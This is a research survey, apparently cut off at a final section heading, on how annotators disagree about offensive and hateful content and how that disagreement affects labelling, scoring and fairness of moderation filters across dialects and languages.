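*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied disagreement among Americans. In the first experiment, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were, then answered questions about their identity and beliefs. Some posts expressed prejudice against Black people (such as a complaint that there is no white history month), others were in African American English, and the rest contained swearing that was not aimed at any group.

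Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Ratings varied much more with people's beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring the correlation shows that this scale accounts for about 26% of the variation in people's average ratings, compared with about 14% for conservative politics and 1% to 2% for race.

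People who were lenient about one kind of post could be strict about another. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each post. Conservatives had rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist than other people did in the first experiment, but they rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, though the first experiment had only about 80 Black participants, so a small difference could have gone undetected. Even so, a developer who recruits a racially balanced panel could get different labels depending on the panel's politics.

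Those differences can also affect how well a filter seems to work. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs than to other people's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, found similar variation in judgements about AI. They asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, similarly found that individuals agreed more at the ends of the hate scale than in the middle. They analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments.

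In the AI study, people who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Liberals had been stricter than conservatives about anti-Black posts, so neither political group is consistently more sensitive.

The measured traits together explained little of the variation, but individuals were still partly consistent in ways that an average doesn't show. Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 requests from ratings of the other 100. Its predictions were off by about 25 points on average when it was given the whole panel's average ratings, and by about 20 when it was given the person's own.

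*Who and What?* (2026) cites some studies that found that annotators' country, race, gender or age affected their judgments, and others that found no effect. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, suggests that the effects depend on the task, and that identity matters less when people judge whether two words are similar than when they judge socially sensitive text. The D3CODE ratings fit this explanation, since annotators from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion than about comments the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators were divided over them.

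### Moderators who apply the same rules

Some of this disagreement might disappear if everyone used the same definition. Davani and colleagues tested this by giving half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. The differences between regions shrank but remained significant.

Moderation decisions on Reddit sometimes conflict, even though the volunteer moderators have written rules and experience applying them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments, taken from five years of public records from 24 Reddit communities. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. About one decision in seven (13.5%) was part of a disputed case.

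Many of these disputes were corrections of decisions made by simple software. One moderation bot removed a comment in which a user called themselves a "fellow europoor" because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the item 95% of the time, while human moderators who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

It is harder to tell how often people disagreed with each other, because the paper gives two counts that can't both be right. In one, 54% of disputed cases involved only human moderators, while in the other only 8% began and ended with a human. Depending on which is closer, disputes between people account for between 1% and 7% of all decisions.

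The disagreement rate among Reddit moderators is far lower than the rate among CREHate's panels, but the two figures measure different things. CREHate's annotators all judged the same posts, whereas a second moderator never reviewed most items on Reddit. A second moderator who did review an item could also see the first one's decision and might have deferred to it. If two moderators had judged every item independently, they would probably have disagreed more often.

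Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases in which a moderator had recorded a specific reason, compared with 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and organised raids by other communities were also more common among disputed cases. Rules about formatting and links caused few disputes. Written rules therefore seem to leave more room for disagreement when moderators have to judge what a user meant than when they can decide from the text alone.

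Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, been in the role 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. It could equally be that senior moderators have more authority to overrule others, since the records do not show which decision better reflected the community's norms.

### How small differences produce opposite labels

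The studies that divide up the variation in ratings all find that groups explain little of it. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed D3CODE and two other datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. The table shows its results with those of the earlier studies.

| Source | Possible explanation for differences in ratings | Share of variation explained |
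|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | Individual differences | 39.5% |
| Davani and colleagues | Country | 2.9% |
| Davani and colleagues | Region | 0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any single demographic trait, including region | At most 6.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| Li and colleagues | The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured variation among people who judged the same text, while the other studies included variation between texts. In every row, though, most of the disagreement is between people the researchers would have put in the same group. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of annotators, who overall gave the same answer 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

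Countries gave different labels to many posts in CREHate, even though nationality explains little of the disagreement, because majority voting can turn a small difference in opinion into opposite labels. Suppose 55% of people in country A and 45% in country B consider a comment offensive. The majority label will be "offensive" in A and "not offensive" in B. But nationality barely affects whether two people agree about the comment. Two randomly chosen people from A will agree 50.5% of the time, and a person from A will agree with a person from B 49.5% of the time.

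If each country convenes a panel and takes a majority vote, a panel of five from A will label the comment offensive 59% of the time, and a panel of five from B 41% of the time. With 1,001 people on each panel, the figures are about 99.9% and 0.1%. The larger panels make the two countries appear to have opposite norms, although 45% of the people in each disagree with their own country's label.

Wang and colleagues showed the same effect of averaging with language models. Telling the models about an annotator's background raised their accuracy in predicting that person's label only from 58.7% to 58.9%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged a text, the squared error fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Averaging tends to cancel out individual quirks but preserves differences that a whole group shares.

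A national average can be useful to a company choosing one rule for millions of people, even though it is a poor predictor of what any one of them will accept. Inferring an individual's views from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. A company that gave each country its own majority label would respect the differences between countries but still overrule large minorities within them. It could measure those minorities by recording the share of people who chose each label. Whether those shares can be used to score a system is a separate problem.

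The biggest differences are also not necessarily the ones a system should accommodate. Racist beliefs predicted Americans' ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race did, but few people would conclude that users with racist beliefs should have their own moderation standard. Davani and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, writing that a group's greater tendency to call content offensive does not necessarily mean that the group should have different moderation policies. Who should set those policies is a question of legitimacy that cannot be settled by counting labels.

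### From paid labels to community norms

In most of these studies, researchers paid people to judge isolated texts and did not measure what those people's communities encourage or enforce. Someone may find a joke offensive and still know that everyone in their circle accepts it, or may enjoy a joke they would never repeat in front of their family. D3CODE's participants gave their own view of how offensive a comment was, and CREHate's annotators applied a United Nations definition of hate speech. Neither study asked people what their community would tolerate. People who disagree about what offends them might agree much more closely about what their neighbours allow.

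Reddit's moderators enforced norms, and their decisions affected other people. But the 24 communities had all volunteered to publish their records, and most were about politics or other controversial subjects, so they may not resemble the rest of Reddit.

The national samples in CREHate and D3CODE do not represent their countries' populations. In CREHate, 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans, so apparent differences between countries could partly reflect differences between generations. CREHate also recruited through different websites in different countries. All its Singaporean annotators described themselves as Asian, a category that combines the country's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. D3CODE used a single recruitment platform but accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well, which excludes most of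 the population in Egypt, Brazil and China.

Language also limits the results. An Egyptian who rates an English comment from an American dataset is judging foreign speech, and may have different standards for Arabic. CREHate included posts from the countries it studied, but only in English, which is not the main language of many South Africans. Participants in D3CODE could say that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, and those in the other regions only 2% to 4%. Since people reading a foreign language should be confused more often, some of them may have guessed instead of choosing this option, which would make regional differences in the ratings harder to interpret.

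Finally, the researchers deliberately chose texts that people were likely to disagree about. Half of D3CODE's comments had divided earlier annotators. CREHate selected equal numbers of local posts that neither, one or both of two initial annotators had considered hateful. People agree much more about obvious abuse and obviously harmless chat, so disagreement on an ordinary website is probably much less common than these figures suggest.

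## How can a system be scored when the right answer is disputed?

A company that records how many annotators chose each label still has to decide which answer counts as correct when it tests a filter. Accuracy, equalized odds and calibration are all measured against the answer it chooses. If the labels follow one community's norm, a filter can do well on all three measures and still treat another community unfairly.

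Suppose a filter judges 100 comments from each of two communities, A and B. Most annotators call 40 comments from each community abusive. In both communities, the filter catches 90% of those and flags 10% of the harmless ones, so equalized odds holds. A's members agree with the labels, but B's members consider 20 of their 40 "abusive" comments friendly, and the filter flagged 18 of those.

| | A and B, by majority labels | B, by its own labels |
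|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 6 of 60 | 24 of 80 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 86% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 74% |

An auditor who has only the majority labels will find nothing wrong. The two communities have equal error rates, equal precision and equal shares of flagged comments. If the filter gives flagged comments a score of 0.86 and the rest 0.07, it is also calibrated for both communities. But by B's own labels, 43% of B's comments that score 0.86 are abusive.

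The majority labels also make a better filter for B look worse. A filter that matched B's norms perfectly would miss half of the comments in B that are labeled abusive, so its measured accuracy there would fall to 80% and it would violate equalized odds. Methods for making a system fairer can't fix this because those methods mostly take the training data as given, as Gordon and colleagues point out.

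*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of the study's participants agreed.

### Majority votes and vote shares

Majority voting works well when annotators are looking for the same answer and make independent mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. It works badly when annotators disagree because their norms differ. Suppose one annotator in ten comes from B, and everyone else reads B's 20 friendly comments as abuse. A random panel of five will have a majority from B less than 1% of the time, and a larger panel even less often, so hiring more annotators gives the company a more reliable record of A's norm.

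Majority voting can also make the labels inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two similar sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different panels of annotators. Most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other does not, so the sentences get opposite labels. Each annotator may have been consistent, but a model trained on the majority labels can't learn that consistency.

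The simplest alternative to training a model on majority answers is to train it on soft labels, the share of votes for each answer, which some datasets record. This assumes that the votes represent the opinions of a larger population. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that representing opinion on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, far more than most datasets have per text.

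Soft labels also don't show who disagreed. B's friendly comments would have a label of 0.9, the same as a comment that a random tenth of annotators had misread. The website also still has to leave each comment up or take it down. A model could predict perfectly that 60% of people find a comment toxic, and the other 40% would still object if the site removed it.

### Scoring decisions by how many people would agree

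*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) scores a filter by the share of people who would agree with each of its decisions. Raw votes are a poor guide to that share because people make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves. The researchers therefore try to estimate each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times.

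Their method starts with annotators who unknowingly labelled the same comment twice. Jigsaw's toxicity dataset contains about 100,000 such repeats. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, the repeated answers differed 29% of the time. If p is the chance that an answer is a slip, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

share of repeats that differ = 2 × p × (1 − p)

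With 29%, p is about 18%. The next step is to remove the slips from the vote. If s is the observed share of "toxic" votes, the share t of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

t = (s − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

The correction changes a split of 60 to 40 to about 65 to 35. Finally, the researchers draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and score the filter against all of those labels.

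The correction greatly lowered the measured performance of a model based on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.97 by majority labels to 0.73 by primary labels, and the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

Most of this loss comes from disagreement between people, which no filter can remove. Gordon and colleagues showed this by scoring an imaginary filter that always gives the majority's answer. On Jigsaw's data its ROC AUC was also 0.73. Its accuracy on other tasks was 63% for judging the credibility of articles, 80% for rating adult content, 91% for recognising objects in images and 99.7% for choosing between meanings of a word. They treat these results as the best any system could achieve. That is strictly true only of accuracy, since a filter could catch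 every toxic comment by flagging everything.

The correction for slips closed only about 27% of the gap between accuracy measured from single answers and accuracy measured from primary labels. This figure comes from 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the primary label was fairly clear.

The method can also discard all of a small minority's votes. If 10% of annotators call a comment friendly and the estimated slip rate for such comments is 10% or more, the method treats all of those votes as mistakes. Even if it counts them, nine people in ten agree with removing B's friendly comments, so the filter still scores well. An auditor would have to calculate the agreement rate separately for B's members to find the problem.

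### Predicting how each annotator would answer

Another approach keeps annotators' labels separate during training. Davani and colleagues built a system with one shared language model and a separate output for each annotator, which predicts that person's labels. The system takes a majority vote only after making these predictions.

They tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The model matched the majority labels slightly better than one trained on those labels directly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of hateful posts caught) of 59.5 against 57.3. It did less well on a dataset about emotions, where it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. That dataset had 82 annotators, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 texts. The approach therefore depends on each annotator having labelled enough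 examples to reveal a pattern.

When the model predicted that annotators would disagree about a post, the real annotators usually had. This predicted disagreement tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A website could use it to send disputed comments to a moderator.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three ways of training on HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. It separates the test posts on which all three annotators agreed from those on which they disagreed, which were about half. In the table, "boundary errors" are wrong answers on posts that some annotators labelled hateful and the rest labelled offensive.

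| Training method | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence on boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Every model was much less accurate on disputed posts than on others, and separate outputs widened the gap from 22 percentage points to 28. On disputed posts labelled offensive, accuracy fell from 45% with majority labels to 25% with separate outputs. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't recover the information lost through voting, and that developers must change how they collect labels.

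The results don't fully support that conclusion. The accuracy figures count the majority label as correct even on posts where the researchers consider it unreliable, so they can't show which model represented the annotators best. The researchers also averaged the separate outputs at the last step, which they acknowledge can hide a minority's answer. They recommend new ways of collecting labels, such as a graded scale of harm, but did not test any of them.

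The confidence figures matter more in practice, because a site that sends only low-confidence cases to moderators would miss many of the errors made by the model trained on majority labels. However, averaging over 106 annotators' outputs tends to lower confidence on any post, so some of the improvement may not come from recognising disputes.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Jury learning predicts each person's rating separately, without letting the largest group decide the outcome. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on the toxicity ratings, from 0 to 4, that 17,280 people gave to 107,620 comments. The model predicts a person's rating of a new comment from the text, the groups the person belongs to and what it has learned about that individual.

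Whoever runs the website then describes a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of these averages is the verdict. In the example, a site could give most of the seats to B's members when judging a comment from B, and the 20 friendly comments would stay up. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would show a user how much the decision depended on who was judging.

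Jury learning reduced the average error in predicting a person's rating from 0.90 to 0.61 points. For Black annotators, whose ratings the standard model predicted least accurately, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the overall improvement came from modeling individuals. Similarly, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, choosing a threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for choosing one for each demographic group.

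Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of Reddit and Discord communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had almost three times the share of non-white members in the original pool of annotators and changed about 14% of the decisions. The changed decisions tended to be on comments that annotators had disagreed about more.

These jurors never meet or deliberate, and the verdict is only a prediction of what they would have said. The method needs personal information about annotators, sometimes including their sexual orientation, which someone might steal. The results also depend on who chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues note that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and that a company might use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. A filter's score against one jury can't show that the company chose the right one.

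### Scoring by the labels of the people concerned

Some researchers decide in advance to count only in-group labels as correct. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. For each post, three members of the group and three other people, all living in the United States, rated how toxic the post would be to that group.

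The two sets of labels differed on 27.5% of posts. As with the national panels in CREHate, chance could explain much of that. If three-quarters of each population considered a post toxic, the majority votes of two three-person panels would still differ 26% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce about as many in each direction. Outsiders more often saw harm where group members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, the reverse was more common.

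Existing filters did badly when scored against in-group labels. Perspective classified 58.6% of the test posts correctly, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%, and OpenAI's general model o4-mini 69.7%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been right about 60% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues then trained versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and scored each version against in-group labels.

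| Labels used for training | Accuracy by in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues read this as support for training on in-group labels. But the test set has only 669 posts, so the difference between the last two rows is about two posts. Most of the improvement came from training on any human labels for this kind of text. In-group labels are still useful for testing because they can reveal errors that don't show up with other labels.

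The posts are also poor evidence about cases like B's friendly comments. They came from a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, and a language model wrote the surrounding conversations. They include little conversation between group members, where outsiders are most likely to mistake friendly language for abuse.

Scoring by in-group labels assumes that the people a comment is about are the right people to ask. It can also overrule minorities within the group. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can't capture the range of views among a group's members.

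### Is hate a matter of opinion?

Researchers who preserve disagreement among annotators often call their approach perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists several reasons for it, including better-calibrated models and more attention to minority voices. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that cleaning disagreement out of a dataset is an oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the text or the context, even in tasks that seem objective.

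Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that this gives equal standing to every opinion about what is racist or sexist. They distinguish offence, a personal reaction that only the reader can gauge, from hate, which depends on whether a statement attacks or stereotypes people for who they are. Stereotypes are shared beliefs that researchers can observe and catalogue. On this view, the claim that women need to be protected expresses a sexist stereotype even if it offends no reader.

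If social facts determine whether a statement is hateful, annotators who disagree about it are not expressing equally valid views. Some lack the experience to recognise a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite research in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Others may recognise a stereotype but avoid calling the statement racist because they agree with it. A minority with the relevant experience can therefore be right when the majority is wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack it.

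The objection is convincing for some disagreements. When annotators with racist beliefs are lenient towards anti-Black posts, a soft label would treat their leniency as one more legitimate perspective. But even if a right answer exists, someone has to find it, and knowing more about a word like "cholo" may not settle whether it is an insult. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms have fuzzy borders and that it may be impossible to know which annotators are qualified to judge every case.

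In the example, perspectivists could accept B's labels because B's members hold a valid view of their own speech, and Cercas Curry and colleagues could accept them because B's members know what the phrase means in their community. If B's members disagreed with each other, a perspectivist would record the split, while someone who thinks there is a correct answer would ask which members understood the phrase best. Researchers could test the second view by asking people with relevant experience to label hate and offence separately. Close agreement about hate but not about offence would support it.

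### Asking for a view or asking people to apply a rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should decide what labels are for before collecting them. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, and differences between them count as information. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, so a disagreement means someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. A researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. A dataset created without choosing between the two approaches serves neither purpose well.

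To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Kappa in the table measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Instructions | Pairs of answers that matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
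| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving people a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal opinions, but detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Like Meta's precision figure, this agreement measures how consistently people apply a rule, not whether the rule is right.

A written rule at least makes the choice of norm visible, so people can challenge it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each text. A developer could then see whether two annotators read the same rule differently or applied different rules.

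Cercas Curry and colleagues reject the premise that hate is subjective and that developers may simply choose whether to encourage or discourage that subjectivity. The distinction is still useful for scoring, because a company can collect both kinds of label. Suppose the majority labels in the example come from a written policy. The filter then follows the policy in 90% of B's comments but matches B's own view in only 74%. Even if the filter followed the policy perfectly, it would match B's view in only 80%. The company would have to change the policy to do better.

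### How much of the disagreement is real?

All of these methods work better if developers can tell a difference of opinion from a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests rating tasks on a three-point scale of subjectivity. In the least subjective tasks, a different answer is probably an error that the developer should correct. In the most subjective tasks, people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, so the developer should keep their differing answers.

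Asking annotators to justify their answers can help to separate careless reading from real disagreement. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some annotators labelled hateful and others offensive. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words both people highlighted made up more than half of all the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation than different ideas of what counts as hateful, though three annotators per post are too few to show whether those ideas come from culture or from individual judgement.

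In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined disagreements more directly. Their dataset contains Reddit conversations in six languages. Annotators described what each comment implied, including whom it was about and whether it concerned their behaviour, nature or situation. The three English annotators later reviewed 47 comments, corrected their own mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements.

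Many of the annotators' differing answers were compatible. For example, one annotator might say that a comment accused the Turkish president of bad behaviour and another that it described harm to Turkish Muslims, when it did both. Before the review, all three annotators had given the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings of a comment. On any one question, at most 9% of comments had a disagreement that the annotators could not explain by errors, compatible answers or defensible readings.

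However, when Schouten and colleagues considered all the questions about a comment together, the annotators agreed fully on only 43% of comments, even after the same allowances. The annotators could also see each other's answers while reviewing their own, which may have made them more willing to call a different answer compatible. And they had already agreed that all 47 comments implied something toxic, so the review could only reveal disagreements about what the comments meant. The annotators' kappa was 0.35 on the earlier question of whether an English comment might be toxic at all.

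## Do automated moderation systems fail some language communities more than others?

Automated moderation systems treat some dialects and languages worse than others. They can over-flag a community, by marking its harmless speech as harmful, or under-protect it, by missing harmful speech aimed at its members or written in its language. The best-known early studies found over-flagging of African American English. Later ones found under-protection in Arabic and Hindi, where a filter can look fair because it flags so little. Researchers know less about how much these errors affect users, because they can usually test a filter but rarely see how a platform uses it.

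### African American English

Many Black Americans use African American English at least some of the time. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that developers often used to train filters. They identified the dialect with a statistical model that had learned which words were common in tweets from areas with many Black residents. In both collections, the more a tweet resembled the dialect, the more likely annotators were to have labeled it offensive or abusive.

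The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows the results for one of these classifiers. "White-aligned" English is English that the statistical model associated with white users.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Flagged as offensive, among tweets with another label | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, but it also flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that annotators had not called offensive. It was wrong about only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, which is possible only if annotators had called at least seven in eight of them offensive. Mistakes about the few remaining tweets therefore barely affected accuracy. If annotators had wrongly called some tweets offensive, the true rate of over-flagging was even higher.

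To test whether annotators had misjudged the dialect, Sap and colleagues paid people to label 1,351 of the tweets again. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. All of them said whether the tweet could offend anyone, and the researchers scored no as 0, maybe as 0.5 and yes as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.44 in each of the other two groups. Annotators told to consider race were also less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally (0.25 against 0.33), but seeing the dialect made no significant difference. So part of the bias came from what annotators assumed about the speaker, although some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

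Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets and ran them on tweets by people who mostly used either African American English or white-aligned English. All five classifiers flagged the African American English group's tweets more often for at least one kind of abuse. One classified 17% of that group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned group's.

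These tweets had no labels, so the comparison shows unequal flagging but not unequal error rates. Different base rates of abusive speech could explain the gap, though Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely for racist speech, since Black Americans are often its targets. They also ran the comparison on only tweets that contained the same slur or insult. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of it.

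LGBTQ communities have similar problems. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, studied "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) that a significant number of prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

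Researchers have continued to find bias against African American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored text in the dialect 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English. The bias also extends to chatbot training. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that score well on reward models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American English. The models often scored the dialect lower than mainstream English and favoured mainstream replies even to people who wrote in the dialect.

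### Both kinds of error in eleven languages

Raising a filter's threshold makes it wrongly flag fewer harmless posts but miss more hateful ones, so Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They tested five openly available systems in English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, using two public test sets, HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, with cases written or checked by native-speaking experts.

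The harmless cases resemble hate speech because they mention minorities, quote hateful remarks to reject them, or swear without attacking anyone. One of the English cases is "We fought hard for queer rights." The hateful cases demean a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A system that relies on vocabulary will tend to misclassify both.

The simplest of the five systems flags any text containing a word from a list of offensive terms. Another is a toxicity classifier. The other three are PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard. These are guard models, which are language models trained to screen requests to a chatbot. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmless cases that the system flagged, and the second is the share of hateful cases that it missed.

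| System | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 31% / 83% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 52% / 40% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Small Qwen3Guard | 41% / 15% | 50% / 33% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Large Qwen3Guard | 26% / 9% | 31% / 16% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 65% / 6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

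The Hindi results show how a low false positive rate can hide under-protection. The Hindi test cases are written in Latin letters, as many people write Hindi online, but the word list contains Hindi only in Devanagari, its own script. The list therefore flagged no harmless Hindi cases, its best result in any language, and missed every hateful one. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would conclude that these four systems treated Hindi speakers best.

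The threshold largely determined which kind of error the toxicity classifier made in each language. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese (58%, against 42% in French) and missed more hate in French (54%, against 25% in Portuguese). *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports similar shifts when language models grade texts with the same meaning in 23 languages. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each language would only partly correct these shifts, because 19% of the variation in scores depended on the particular combination of language and text.

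Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system recognised hate regardless of its threshold. They used ROC AUC, which is how often a system ranked a hateful case above a harmless one (50% for guessing). They compared this with individual native speakers' accuracy on the same cases, averaged over the hateful and harmless ones. That accuracy ranged from 70% to 99% depending on the language. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The comparison favours the systems, because it uses their full ranking, while each person gave only a yes or no.

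Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The guard models matched them because the cases were contested, not because the models did unusually well in French. The English test set kept only cases that most annotators had labelled as intended, which raised the human standard. Even with English excluded, the systems fell short in 46 of 50 combinations.

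Larger models did better than a small one in most languages, but barely improved on it in Arabic and Hindi, where it was worst. Across nine languages, the small Qwen3Guard ranked a hateful case above a harmless one 65% of the time on average, compared with 81% for both the large version and PolyGuard. In Arabic, the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. PolyGuard's training had included both languages. Native speakers could tell the cases apart, scoring 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. A company that switched from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one would improve its average, but the gap between its best and worst languages would grow from 20 percentage points to 29.

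Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both happen because the systems judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. They would prefer systems that recognise harmful behaviour, such as an adult asking a child to keep their chats secret. The results fit this explanation but don't show that such systems would solve the problem, because the researchers didn't test one. The researchers also have an interest in the answer, since Sabadin and Harding founded and help run Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems, and Kingston advises it. They have released their code and results, so others can check the measurements.

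Also, developers designed the three guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. That could explain some of the over-flagging, since a cautious chatbot might reasonably flag a request that quotes hate. It less convincingly explains why the models missed so much more hate in Arabic and Hindi than in English.

Written test cases help isolate a weakness because the tester controls the wording and knows the intended meaning. They can't measure how many people the weakness affects, since the cases are deliberately difficult and real users may write differently. The tests probably understate the differences between languages because none of the eleven languages has very little training data.

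### How large a gap would chance produce?

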